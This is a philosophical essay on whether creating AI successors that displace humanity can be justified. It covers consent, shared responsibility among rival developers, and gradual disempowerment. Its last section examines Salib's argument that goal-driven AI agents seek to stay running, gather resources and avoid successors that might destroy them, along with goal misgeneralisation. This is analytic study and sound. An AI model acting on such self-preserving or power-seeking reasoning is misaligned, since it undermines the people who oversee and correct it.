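Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, imagine that the Earth has become uninhabitable for carbon-based life and propose leaving silicon successors behind. They would give an AI system as much knowledge as possible and the behavioural dispositions of humans at their best, rather than copy anyone's mind into a machine, which would be difficult.

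The creator of such a successor displaces nobody, because people would lose their place even if she built nothing. She is like a landowner who knows that a flood will soon drive everyone off her estate for good, and who leaves a machine on the hill to look after the parish records.

The philosopher Walter Glannon asked whether such successors would have any value. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that even successors who felt nothing could bear witness to what humans had done. Such successors might also bring consciousness back, either by making machines conscious or by speeding up natural processes like those that first produced conscious life. Glannon also wondered whether machines that always chose rightly would be better than fallible humans. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that the successors would be fallible too, because they would need some freedom to cope with a changing planet. Even if they started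 out less selfish than we are, they might still fail to build a good society.

Lavazza and Vilaça also doubt that the successors would be categorically different from us. They cite an experiment in which ChatGPT-4's results on personality and behavioural tests closely resembled those of people from many countries. This is weak evidence, since a system can imitate human responses without having the traits the tests are meant to measure.

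Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, objects that Lavazza and Vilaça accept extinction too quickly, when the same effort could go into preventing it. He calls their proposal an insurance policy and points out that it may not work if AI itself causes the extinction. A superintelligent AI that wiped us out might also destroy our successors, or take the computers they need. A friendly AI strong enough to protect them could presumably have protected us as well.

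Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, reply that they also want to avoid extinction, and that we can work on preventing it while preparing successors. They add that an AI designed to save us could also go wrong. This is reasonable as long as the preparations are cheap. But fire insurance pays to rebuild your own house, whereas preparing successors would benefit somebody else, so it makes sense to spend much more on preventing extinction.

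Erler has a further objection, about consciousness, which also affects Shiller's argument. He thinks few of us would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, with encyclopaedic knowledge or extraordinary skill at chess but no awareness of anything. He grants that on some theories a person could survive as an unconscious machine if her beliefs, desires and memories continued in it, but he doesn't find those theories fully persuasive. He also doubts that a world of brilliant, unconscious machines making discoveries that nobody ever noticed would have much value.

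Lavazza and Vilaça partly agree, since they say that new forms of life would have value in the full sense once they became conscious. They suggest that researchers might combine computers with brain tissue grown in a laboratory. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to leave unconscious machines behind if nothing better is ready in time. If the alternative is to leave nothing, it is hard to see who would be wronged.

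### The search for a worthy successor

Others want a successor even if humans could stay. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the AI entrepreneur Daniel Faggella argues that the purpose of developing AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humankind, an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future of life instead of us. His two main criteria are that it should be conscious and that it should keep developing new powers and forms of value, which he calls autopoiesis. A successor could meet both criteria and still treat us cruelly.

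Faggella has interviewed scientists and philosophers about what such a successor should be like. The title of his interview *Martin Rees* gives the astronomer's view that we should step aside if the machines are conscious. In his interview *Joe Carlsmith*, the successor is a wiser civilisation that uses AI and need not displace anyone. *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists consciousness, separate individuals, and interests such as art and philosophy as things to look for in a successor. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would still study physics to make more of them, but it might have no use for music.

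In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a worthy successor. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said there that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, which Samuel notes would be normal to say in most circles. Samuel calls for a new humanism before the successionists win.

It is hard to tell how many successionists there are. According to Futurism, Jaron Lanier thinks they are few but hold very influential positions. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly argued at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

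*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that successionism may spread because the dangers of AI are painful to think about, and seeing replacement as heroic or inevitable is a relief. This might explain why some people believe in successionism, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, just as fear of death doesn't show that their opponents are wrong. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* argues that we shouldn't yet rule out every form of successionism, because once we say what makes humans valuable, we have to admit that something else might have more of it.

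Some successionists could also deny that replacement would end humanity. Finneron-Burns (2024), in *'Humanity'*, imagines a virus that permanently removes everyone's ability to reason. Our species would survive, but there would be no more science, art or complex language, and many people would say that humanity had ended. This suggests that "humanity" may refer to what we can do rather than to our species. If so, she points out, humanity could continue without any humans.

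Even if that definition is right, it doesn't settle whether replacement wrongs anyone. A football club can survive after its owner sacks the whole team, but the players can still complain.

### Partiality and the charge of speciesism

Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, agrees that a theory on which only biological humans have value would be hard to justify. She opposes replacing humans because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She wouldn't let anyone kill or sterilise her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people. She could accept very gradual change if each generation came from the one before and endorsed the next. She could also accept a worthy successor if extinction were nearly inevitable anyway.

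One commenter replies that evolution also gave him a wish to hurt people who oppose him, and that he works hard to suppress it. This shows that a preference isn't acceptable just because it's natural. But we can distinguish that wish from partiality to humans by what each does to others. A mother who reads to her own son every night and not to the boy next door wrongs nobody, but she would wrong the boy if she stole his books. Similarly, partiality to humans seems fine when it means we keep having children, and much worse when it means we mistreat successors who already exist.

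Shiller thinks our attachment to our own species resembles well-known biases in favour of our own sex or race. Such a bias is usually called speciesism, a term Peter Singer made famous in his work on animals. If a successor can suffer as we do, its suffering matters as much as ours, whatever the successor is made of. This is a strong reason not to torture a successor, but a much weaker reason to build one. A landlord who turns away a family because of their race wrongs that family, but if we never create successors, there is nobody we have turned away.

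In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who come to Earth and conclude, after careful thought, that the world would be better without us. Some people might agree and help them. Williams thought it would be appropriate to ask those people, "Whose side are you on?" He held that our values are human values, and that there is no cosmic point of view from which someone could show that we don't matter. Peter Singer answered that people have asked the same question in racial and national conflicts, where it is usually a bad guide to what is right.

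Singer is right that loyalty can't justify everything. But Williams's humans only want to stay where they are, not to rule the aliens or take their planet, and we generally think a group may defend its place against people who would put it to better use.

Successors that already exist in very large numbers still pose a difficulty. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review by Eric Schwitzgebel, considers whether the combined interests of many sentient AI systems could outweigh those of humans. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, he allows that successors might have some morally important capacity that we lack, as we have capacities that simpler creatures lack. However, he is attracted to the egalitarian view that each person counts once. On that view, a genius has no stronger claim to a cottage than its less intelligent occupant, but a thousand residents may together have a stronger claim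 to land than forty. A creator who builds the thousand can therefore make it wrong for the forty to keep the land, without consulting them.

### What the tenants would have to agree to

The owner doesn't need her tenants' permission for everything that affects them. For example, she may rent an empty cottage to a noisy family. And the agent's plan evicts nobody, so it might seem that she is only choosing new tenants.

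But the plan is permanent and covers every cottage, so a tenant's daughter can never take over his home, and the last few tenants will grow old among neighbours who may not even be conscious. Tenants who hated the plan could move to another village, but humanity would have nowhere else to go if creators did this to it.

The owner also can't defend the plan as an ordinary risk. A surgical patient accepts a risk because she may get better, and a village may accept the risks of a new road because its people will use it. If replacement succeeds, most of the benefits go to residents who don't exist yet, while the tenants bear the risk that it will go wrong. Generous tenants might accept that arrangement, but the owner can't make that choice for them.

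Suppose the owner calls a meeting and 39 of the 40 tenants vote for the plan. A majority can fairly decide where to put the road, since the road has to go somewhere. But the tenants don't all have to make the same choice about their cottages. Thirty-nine can give theirs up to artificial residents, and the fortieth can keep hers and pass it on to her daughter. So the vote authorises the owner to replace the 39 but not the woman who said no. If the plan works only with all 40 cottages, the owner needs every tenant's agreement.

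Even majority consent would be hard to obtain from humanity. Häggström suggested elections in which voters understand the risks of AI, but an election in one country can't authorise something that happens to everyone, and no world body has a mandate from eight billion people to end their species. Requiring everyone to agree would in practice forbid ever replacing humanity completely. This seems acceptable to me, because those who want artificial descendants could still have them.

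The conditions of the vote matter too. The tenants would have to know what the owner knows, including that nobody can tell whether the new residents would feel anything, and be free to refuse without losing their heating. The agent shouldn't write the leaflets or count the votes. The vote would have to come before the agent builds any residents, because otherwise the agent could win by making a few hundred supporters the night before. If these supporters were moral patients, it would be hard to justify ignoring them, but the tenants shouldn't lose their say because someone created enough voters to outnumber them.

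Children pose a special difficulty. If the youngest tenant is three, she may be the last human on the estate, so she has more to lose than any of the adults, and they can't give up her future as if it were their own. The fairest solution is probably to proceed in stages and let each generation decide whether to continue, much as Panickssery suggests. This would be slow, but if artificial lives will be better than ours for millions of years, starting a century later loses very little of the benefit.

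Forethought, a research organisation, presents a case for handing many important decisions to AI systems because they will decide much better than we do. It favours systems that can revise their values after careful reflection, because a future locked into something close to today's human values probably misses almost all the value it could have had. It also considers the worry that handing over these decisions would disenfranchise humans.

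The agent may well understand better than the tenants what would improve the estate. That is a good reason for them to listen to it, and perhaps to vote for its plan. If years of discussion don't convince them, they may just be stubborn, but they still have the right to decide who lives in their homes, just as a patient may refuse an operation that would do her good.

### Whether a good outcome could excuse the creator

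Courts have considered whether success makes up for a lack of consent. In *Mohr v. Williams*, a Minnesota case from 1905, a woman agreed to an operation on her right ear. While she was unconscious, the surgeon decided that her left ear needed treatment more urgently and operated on it instead, although he could have woken her and asked. The court accepted that he was skilful and meant well, but held that operating without her consent was unlawful unless there was an emergency.

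If the estate flourishes, the owner has done much less harm than if it had fallen into ruin, and people may blame her less. But she never had the right to make the decision alone, and the good outcome doesn't change that. She also couldn't have known how it would turn out. If we excused every creator whose gamble succeeded, other creators would have a reason to gamble too.

An emergency would give the owner a better excuse for not asking. A doctor may operate on an unconscious stranger who is bleeding to death, because nearly everyone would want that and there is no time to ask. A creator who had only days to leave successors behind on a dying planet could offer a similar excuse. The owner can't if she had three years to write to forty households.

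The agent might hope that people will approve afterwards. If the tenants live with the new residents for a while and are glad of the change, they can forgive her for not asking. Their forgiveness counts for something, provided that she hasn't altered them to make them glad. But on a larger scale, the people whose forgiveness matters most may be gone by the time anyone can judge the outcome. The artificial residents will probably approve, since they exist because of her decision, but they can't forgive her on the tenants' behalf. If she built them partly for their own sake and they live well, they have good reason to be grateful to her, though the last tenant can still resent her for never having asked.

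## Many creators, rivals and the claim that someone else would build it

So far the owner of the estate has been the only person who could build her agent. Now suppose that a software firm wrote most of it, her bank pressed her to use it, and her bookkeeper connected it to the accounts. Suppose also that a rival landlord was about to buy her out and install the same agent. She can say that she did only a small part of the work, and that her tenants would have ended up under the agent anyway. Companies that build AI can offer both defences, and both are harder to answer than a plea of ignorance.

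### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. In *The Problem of Many Hands* (2012), Ibo van de Poel and colleagues define it more strictly as a case in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is.

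In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The assistant bosun, who should have closed the doors, was asleep. The bosun was nearby but didn't think closing them was his job. The chief officer thought he saw someone coming to do it and went up to the bridge. The captain couldn't see the doors from there and assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. Managers on shore had turned down requests for a warning light. Several of these people were at fault, but each for something that seems much less serious than causing 193 deaths. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the case collapsed because they couldn't show that any one senior person was guilty of it.

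Hundreds of people at one company may help build a successor. One engineer improves the agent's memory, another connects it to the internet and a manager sets the release date. The memory engineer may not know whether anyone can still switch the agent off, and the colleague who does know may have had no part in the decision to release it. If nobody has both enough control and enough knowledge, nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. But if the directors divided up the work so that nobody would ask awkward questions, they are to blame for that.

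### Complicity, companies and roles

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would still have burned even if any one crew had stayed home. Kutz thinks each airman is nonetheless accountable for the firestorm because he intended to do his part in the raid. On this view, people are accountable for what they set out to do together, even if each makes little difference.

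A memory engineer whose company is building a successor is accountable for the displacement itself if she knows about the project and means to help. Having 900 colleagues doesn't reduce her blame to a 900th, because blame isn't a fixed amount divided among them, though the person who runs the project may deserve far more. It's less clear whether the company's cook is accountable, since he may not intend to help build the successor.

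Kutz's account works less well for rivals. The airmen who bombed Dresden were on the same side, but most developers would be glad if their competitors gave up. Each developer takes part in its own project and can't easily be said to take part in its competitors' projects.

Another answer is to hold the company responsible as well as its members. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), explain how a group can reach a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose a company's rule is to release an agent only if it is safe enough and customers really need it. Its three directors disagree:

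| | Safe enough? | Do customers need it? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two conditions and then applies the rule, it releases the agent, although two of the three directors oppose this. It would be odd to hold B and C fully responsible for that decision, but we can still criticise the company for it and demand that it change its procedure.

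Five rival companies have no common board to criticise. But Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to organise themselves when they obviously need to. An example is a group of passengers in a train carriage who watch one man strangle another, when none of them could stop him alone. Rivals who can see that their race endangers everyone therefore have a duty to try to coordinate, even if no body exists yet to help them.

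The most practical answer is to give someone responsibility for a specific check in advance. If a ship's captain must confirm that the doors are shut before sailing, he can't excuse himself by saying that nobody told him they were open. An AI company can likewise name the person who must check that its agents can be switched off. But that person needs the power to halt the release, because if she can only report problems, her role is mostly to take the blame.

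### If I don't, someone else will

A man who takes a wallet from a station bench can't justify keeping it by saying that the next passenger would have taken it. The excuse is more tempting when the harm is going to happen anyway and refusing requires a large sacrifice. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover distinguishes the claim that one's contribution is very small from the claim that the outcome will be exactly the same without it.

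Glover answers the claim about small contributions with a story about 100 villagers, each of whom has a lunch of 100 beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager notices the loss of a single bean, and each bandit goes home believing he has harmed nobody. But the villagers are just as hungry as they were the week before. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a harm, each person is responsible for his share, even if that share is too small to detect.

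He thinks consequences matter a great deal, so he takes more seriously the claim that the outcome will be exactly the same. But he warns that this claim is true less often than people suppose. Someone who refuses may encourage others to refuse, and someone who agrees may find it easier to agree to something worse next time.

Bernard Williams thought that judging an act only by its consequences leaves something out. In a 1973 essay he describes George, a chemist who has poor health and small children and can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will otherwise go to a man with no scruples, who will probably push the research along faster.

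If only the outcome mattered, George should take the job and work slowly. Williams thinks George is allowed to refuse, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people will do if we refuse. A theory that requires George to abandon his deepest commitments whenever someone worse would take the job leaves him with hardly any life of his own.

Williams argues persuasively that George may refuse the job, but he doesn't show that accepting it would be wrong. If George slows the research, he may save lives. The danger is that many people like George will take such jobs, each expecting to slow the research, and that together they will give the laboratory a skilled staff that advances it.

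### Five firms

Suppose five firms are building successors, and together they will displace everyone else. How well the claim that someone else would build it excuses any one firm depends on what would happen if that firm stopped.

If one firm's withdrawal would delay displacement by six months, the firm can truthfully say that displacement would come anyway, but not that its own work makes no difference. For eight billion people, six months adds up to four billion person-years of having some say over their future. If the firm has a thousand engineers who contribute equally, each brings displacement forward by a little over four hours, which is a small loss for any one person but totals about four million person-years across everyone.

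The firm might reply that delay also does harm. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI brings such cures, a six-month delay means that some people will die who would otherwise have lived. This is a serious reason to hurry, but it assumes that the firm's work does good, so the firm can't also claim that its work changes nothing.

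Now suppose that any three of the five firms are enough to cause displacement, and that extra firms don't speed anything up. If one or two firms leave, displacement still happens on the same day. Only a third withdrawal would prevent it. Each firm can therefore correctly say that it would achieve nothing by leaving on its own.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither person makes a difference to whether he dies, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither has done anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm on its own. The five firms together displace everyone else, and any three of them could have prevented it, so every firm belongs to a group that could have done so.

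This shows why the firms can be to blame, but it is less helpful to a firm deciding whether to leave. If the other four are certain to carry on, leaving would put its staff out of work and save nobody, but few firms can be certain of that. A firm's withdrawal is decisive when exactly two of the other four also leave. There are six possible pairs, so if each rival independently has a 10% chance of leaving, the chance of this is 6 × 0.1² × 0.9², or about 5%. When everyone's future is at stake, a 5% chance of preventing the loss is a strong reason to leave. The true figure could be higher, because one firm's departure may persuade others to follow.

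A firm can also promise to stop as soon as two others do. It gives up almost nothing if nobody else makes the same promise, and if three firms make it, displacement doesn't happen. So as long as each firm can check that the others keep the promise, the claim that someone else would build the successor gives no firm a reason to withhold it. A firm that wouldn't stop even after two others had is continuing for some reason other than its rivals.

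Real developers don't know which of these cases they are in, and they have an interest in believing that withdrawing would be useless. They can, however, consider how far ahead they are. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judges that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier and that the others will find it hard to catch up. If so, either company could probably delay development by stopping. The larger a developer's lead, the weaker its claim that someone else would have built the same thing at the same time.

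### What rival developers asked for in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The statement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement didn't ask anyone to stop or pause. OpenAI backed it as a company, saying that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it.

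People often compare the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. A promise to stop is then unreliable without enforcement, because each side would gain by breaking it. But some developers may sincerely prefer stopping together to winning alone. Their only problem is that they don't trust one another, and inspections might be enough to solve it. They also have a better excuse for racing than a developer that would race ahead as soon as its rivals stopped, since that developer can hardly blame its rivals for the race.

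In a September 2026 letter, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on AI developers to work together and said that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

On 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

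The endorsements varied. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about pacing and also promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" without naming any policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would protect people from misuse of a product, but it would help little if the danger came from agents inside the company.

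Governments were less willing. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China. The companies may also be unable to make a deal by themselves. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* notes that a private agreement between competitors could count as a cartel, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. This is a real excuse for not signing one, but no competition law forbids a company from slowing down on its own.

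Some creators have delayed their own work. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman say in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at "a real competitive cost". On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, adds that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the delay.

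These pauses are short, but they show that when a developer says it can't slow down alone, it usually means that slowing down is expensive. Expense can be a fair excuse. We don't expect a baker to give up his shop to make the town's traffic slightly safer. But it is a much weaker excuse when the danger is as grave as these developers say, and Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before it announced the delay.

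In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that halting AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He also argues that a careful company can make the total risk lower than if the company didn't exist, because others copy its good practices to compete for staff and customers. This argument resembles the older chemist's advice to George, except that Amodei wants the research to succeed.

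OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators is some evidence that good practices spread. But George could lower the risk by working slowly, whereas Amodei accepts that his strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. To know whether Anthropic has made the world safer, we would have to compare its effect on other companies' safety with its effect on their speed. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, and its founders aren't neutral judges. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

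OpenAI went further in one respect when Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Anyone who means this can't use rivals to justify building it once control is at stake, because the commitment holds whatever the rivals do. But it isn't clear who would decide that control was at stake.

By the end of November both companies wanted shared rules, and Amodei wanted them written into law, including the power to block dangerous training and releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objected that small companies, unlike large ones, can't absorb the cost of such rules. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports his objection and notes that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Sacks may be right that the rules would suit Anthropic.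 That is a good reason for lawmakers to write them carefully and exempt small firms that pose little danger, but it doesn't show that the companies could have solved the problem without them. A developer that has asked for a law is still responsible for what it does before the law takes effect.

### Shared responsibility in *Magnifica Humanitas*

Christopher Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, spoke about the same pressures at the Vatican on 25 May 2026, two months before the employees' statement. He was speaking at the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which concerns the protection of the human person in the age of AI and treats responsibility for it as shared. Olah said that ambition, competition and financial pressure influence developers, who therefore can't set the ethical limits of AI by themselves. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world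 to 'disarm' AI* (2026) quotes his request for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing".

A developer could use the idea of shared responsibility as an excuse, since people can easily leave a shared duty to others. Earlier Catholic teaching tries to prevent this. In *Reconciliatio et Paenitentia* (1984), John Paul II wrote that social evils result from many personal sins, and he counted among the sinners those who could limit an evil but stay silent, and those who take refuge in the idea that the world can't be changed. On this view, the director who sets the pace, the investor who demands it and the official who looks away are each guilty of their own part in a bad system. Olah's critics would also be guilty if they saw a danger and kept quiet about it.

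This view also fits what the developers say about incentives. A decent person who does something reckless because of competition is still responsible for it, although the competition can explain why she did it and may make us blame her less.

### Whether succession is inevitable

The excuse that someone else will build it concerns the next few years. Richard Sutton, who asked whether any parent would want an off switch for a child, makes a much stronger claim. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession to AI, or to humans whom AI has enhanced, is inevitable:

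1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power.

The first step is true today, but people without a common government have sometimes agreed to stop doing something profitable. In 1987 countries began to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and nearly every state later joined them. Agreement was easier in that case because industry soon found substitutes and nobody hoped to gain world power from the chemicals. The example shows that agreement is possible here, but not that it is likely.

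The last step, from greater intelligence to power, is also less certain than it looks. Among humans, the most intelligent people are seldom in charge. Sutton could reply that the gap between us and a superintelligence would be more like the gap between chimpanzees and humans, and chimpanzees live where we let them. But chimpanzees didn't design us and had no chance to decide what we would want.

Even if he is right, his argument doesn't establish when succession will happen, so it can't excuse anyone for the timing. A murderer can't plead that his victim would have died eventually, because he is responsible for the years he took. The argument can't excuse the way succession happens either. A nurse who lets a dying patient suffer when a cheap drug would help isn't excused by the fact that the patient was dying. If succession is certain to come within three centuries, it still matters greatly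 whether it comes in three years, whether people agree to it, and whether the successors can feel anything.

Peter van Inwagen argued in 1978 that a person is responsible for a state of affairs only if she could have prevented it. On his principle, no creator could be responsible for the fact that humans are succeeded at some time, if that is inevitable. She could still be responsible for the particular succession she brings about, because she could have prevented it. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza reject the principle. They think that a woman who freely launches a missile at a city can be responsible for the city being bombed, even if someone else would have ensured the bombing had she hesitated. On either view, the inevitability of succession excuses very little of what creators actually do.

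Calling a successor inevitable is also suspect when the people who say so are building it. If depositors believe that a bank is bound to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, if five firms each build a successor because they are sure the others will, the outcome looks inevitable to each of them, although it results entirely from their own decisions.

Developers who talk about inevitability don't all mean what Sutton means. In January 2026 Amodei described the arrival of very powerful AI as a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He thinks people can't avoid the test but can still pass or fail it, and in his November essay he says the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI. That view leaves builders with a great deal of responsibility.

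### Displacement that nobody decides

Each of the five firms at least decides to build a successor, but there may be no such decision in the gradual displacement that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They argue that people could lose their influence because existing trends and incentives continue, without any single breakthrough or hostile AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event.

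Suppose a county has a hundred estates. One owner installs an agent because her bookkeeper has retired. The next does it because her costs are now higher than her neighbour's. The bank starts offering better terms to estates with agents because their accounts arrive on time, and the county council buys its own agent to deal with the others. Ten years later, no tenant can find a human with the authority to mend a roof, even though every step had a sensible reason and nobody proposed that agents should run the county.

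The usual ways of assigning blame work badly here. The owners had no common plan, so they aren't complicit in Kutz's main sense, and he found harms like pollution from millions of cars much harder to explain than the bombing of Dresden. Tracing responsibility back to earlier decisions leads to a hundred small choices that were mostly reasonable. Parfit's idea works better because the choices together took something from the tenants, but an owner who had no way of knowing about the other ninety-nine has a good excuse.

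Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) is about harms to which many people contribute. She describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat when the building is sold. Sandy can't afford anything near her job or pay the deposit on a place further away, and she faces homelessness even though the landlords, agents and employers she deals with all follow the rules. Young thinks it is a mistake to look for someone to blame. She argues that everyone whose actions help to keep such a system going shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. How much each person should do depends on their power, how much they benefit, their interest in change and their ability to organise with others.

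On Young's view, the companies that sell the agents have a large responsibility, because they have the most power over how the agents work and they profit from every sale. The bank could change its terms in a week. The tenants have little power, but they have the strongest interest in change and can organise, so they share the responsibility even though they are the ones who lose. Young would say that sharing it isn't a punishment, and that reforms which leave out the people affected usually go wrong.

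*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly places much of the work "downstream", with those who manage how AI enters society and make sure that people's needs are met. That is sensible, since no software company can decide how a county will house and employ people. But the companies still bear some responsibility, because they know how many agents they have sold and the owners don't.

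Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to Young's book, objects that Young lets people off too easily. If someone has a responsibility to help change a system and does nothing for years, we can surely blame them for those years. This seems right, and it means a displacement nobody chose can become somebody's fault while it is still going on. In the county's first year, perhaps no one could have seen what was happening. By the fifth, the council had received complaints from tenants who couldn't reach a person, and it had a list of every estate that had installed an agent. The councillors were in a position to connect the two, even if they never did.

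## When the creator is itself an artificial agent

Suppose the agent that runs the estate concludes that a more capable agent would run it better. If it builds one, the new agent might displace the old one, as the old one displaced the owner. An agent that foresaw this might refuse to build a successor, which would reassure people who worry about machines that improve themselves. If it goes ahead, the tenants will want to know whether the owner still has to answer for what the new agent does.

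### Salib's argument

Many forecasts of catastrophe assume that an AI system able to improve itself would do so, because being more capable helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most such systems would have good reasons not to:

1. An agent can be very capable and still have almost any goal.
2. Whatever its goal is, it will usually do better by staying in operation and getting more resources.
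3. An agent that builds a more capable one can't easily make sure that the two will have the same goals.
4. A more capable agent with different goals would have reason to take its creator's resources or destroy it, and would probably succeed.
5. So an agent that understands this has reason not to build a more capable one until it knows how to give it the right goals.

Salib, a legal scholar, takes steps 1 and 2 from the usual argument that AI threatens humans, and says the argument works just as well when the creator is a machine. In his example, a system that makes paper clips builds a stronger system to collect steel. The stronger system starts dismantling the hardware the first one runs on, and the first system then recognizes its mistake. When he writes that a machine "fears" this, he means only that it would act as if it did.

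The argument applies to agents with long-term goals. An agent that wants only to finish this year's accounts has no reason to fear a successor that will take over next year.

The parallel with humans is also inexact, because a person cares about her work and her life for their own sake and may lose either one even if her successor wants exactly what she wants. An agent that cares only about paper clips would lose nothing that matters to it if its successor made more of them. Salib acknowledges in a footnote that such an agent might gladly accept replacement.

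### Whether it could pass on its goals

A machine seems to have an advantage over humans in passing its goals to a successor. Nobody can write down everything that humans care about, but engineers train many systems with an objective function, an explicit formula that scores their performance. A system trained this way to make paper clips could copy its formula into its successor.

Salib thinks an AI that builds a successor might create a competitor. If the scoring formula gives credit only for paper clips that a system makes itself, the two systems will compete for steel. They could share a single score instead, but a system may not come to care about what its score measures. If training rewarded the older system for bending wire into clips, it may have learned to value bending. Its successor may find that casting clips is faster and learn to value casting. Each would then consider the other's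 use of steel wasteful, even though both make paper clips.

Researchers have seen this kind of mistake in a simple game. Salib describes a system that earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each one. During training there were always more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When researchers gave the system twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

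An agent could avoid retraining by making exact copies of itself. Salib replies that if an agent wants to bend metal *itself*, a copy is another rival, and he expects most agents to have goals like this because training rewards a system for what it does. This is less certain than he suggests, because a system that answers customers' questions in training would earn the same reward whether it wanted customers to get answers or wanted to be the one who gave them. If it only wanted customers to get answers, it could welcome a copy.

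### Whether the successor would be the same agent

An agent might instead rewrite its own code and regard the result as itself. Salib sets aside whether it would be the same agent, because the agent would care about whether its goals survive. Suppose a pill would make a mother a genius but leave her indifferent to her children. She would still be alive afterwards, but most mothers would refuse it. Once she had changed, she wouldn't want to change back. Replying to a reader's question about a shorter online version of the paper, Salib doubts that an agent could catch such a change in time unless it could interpret its own inner workings.

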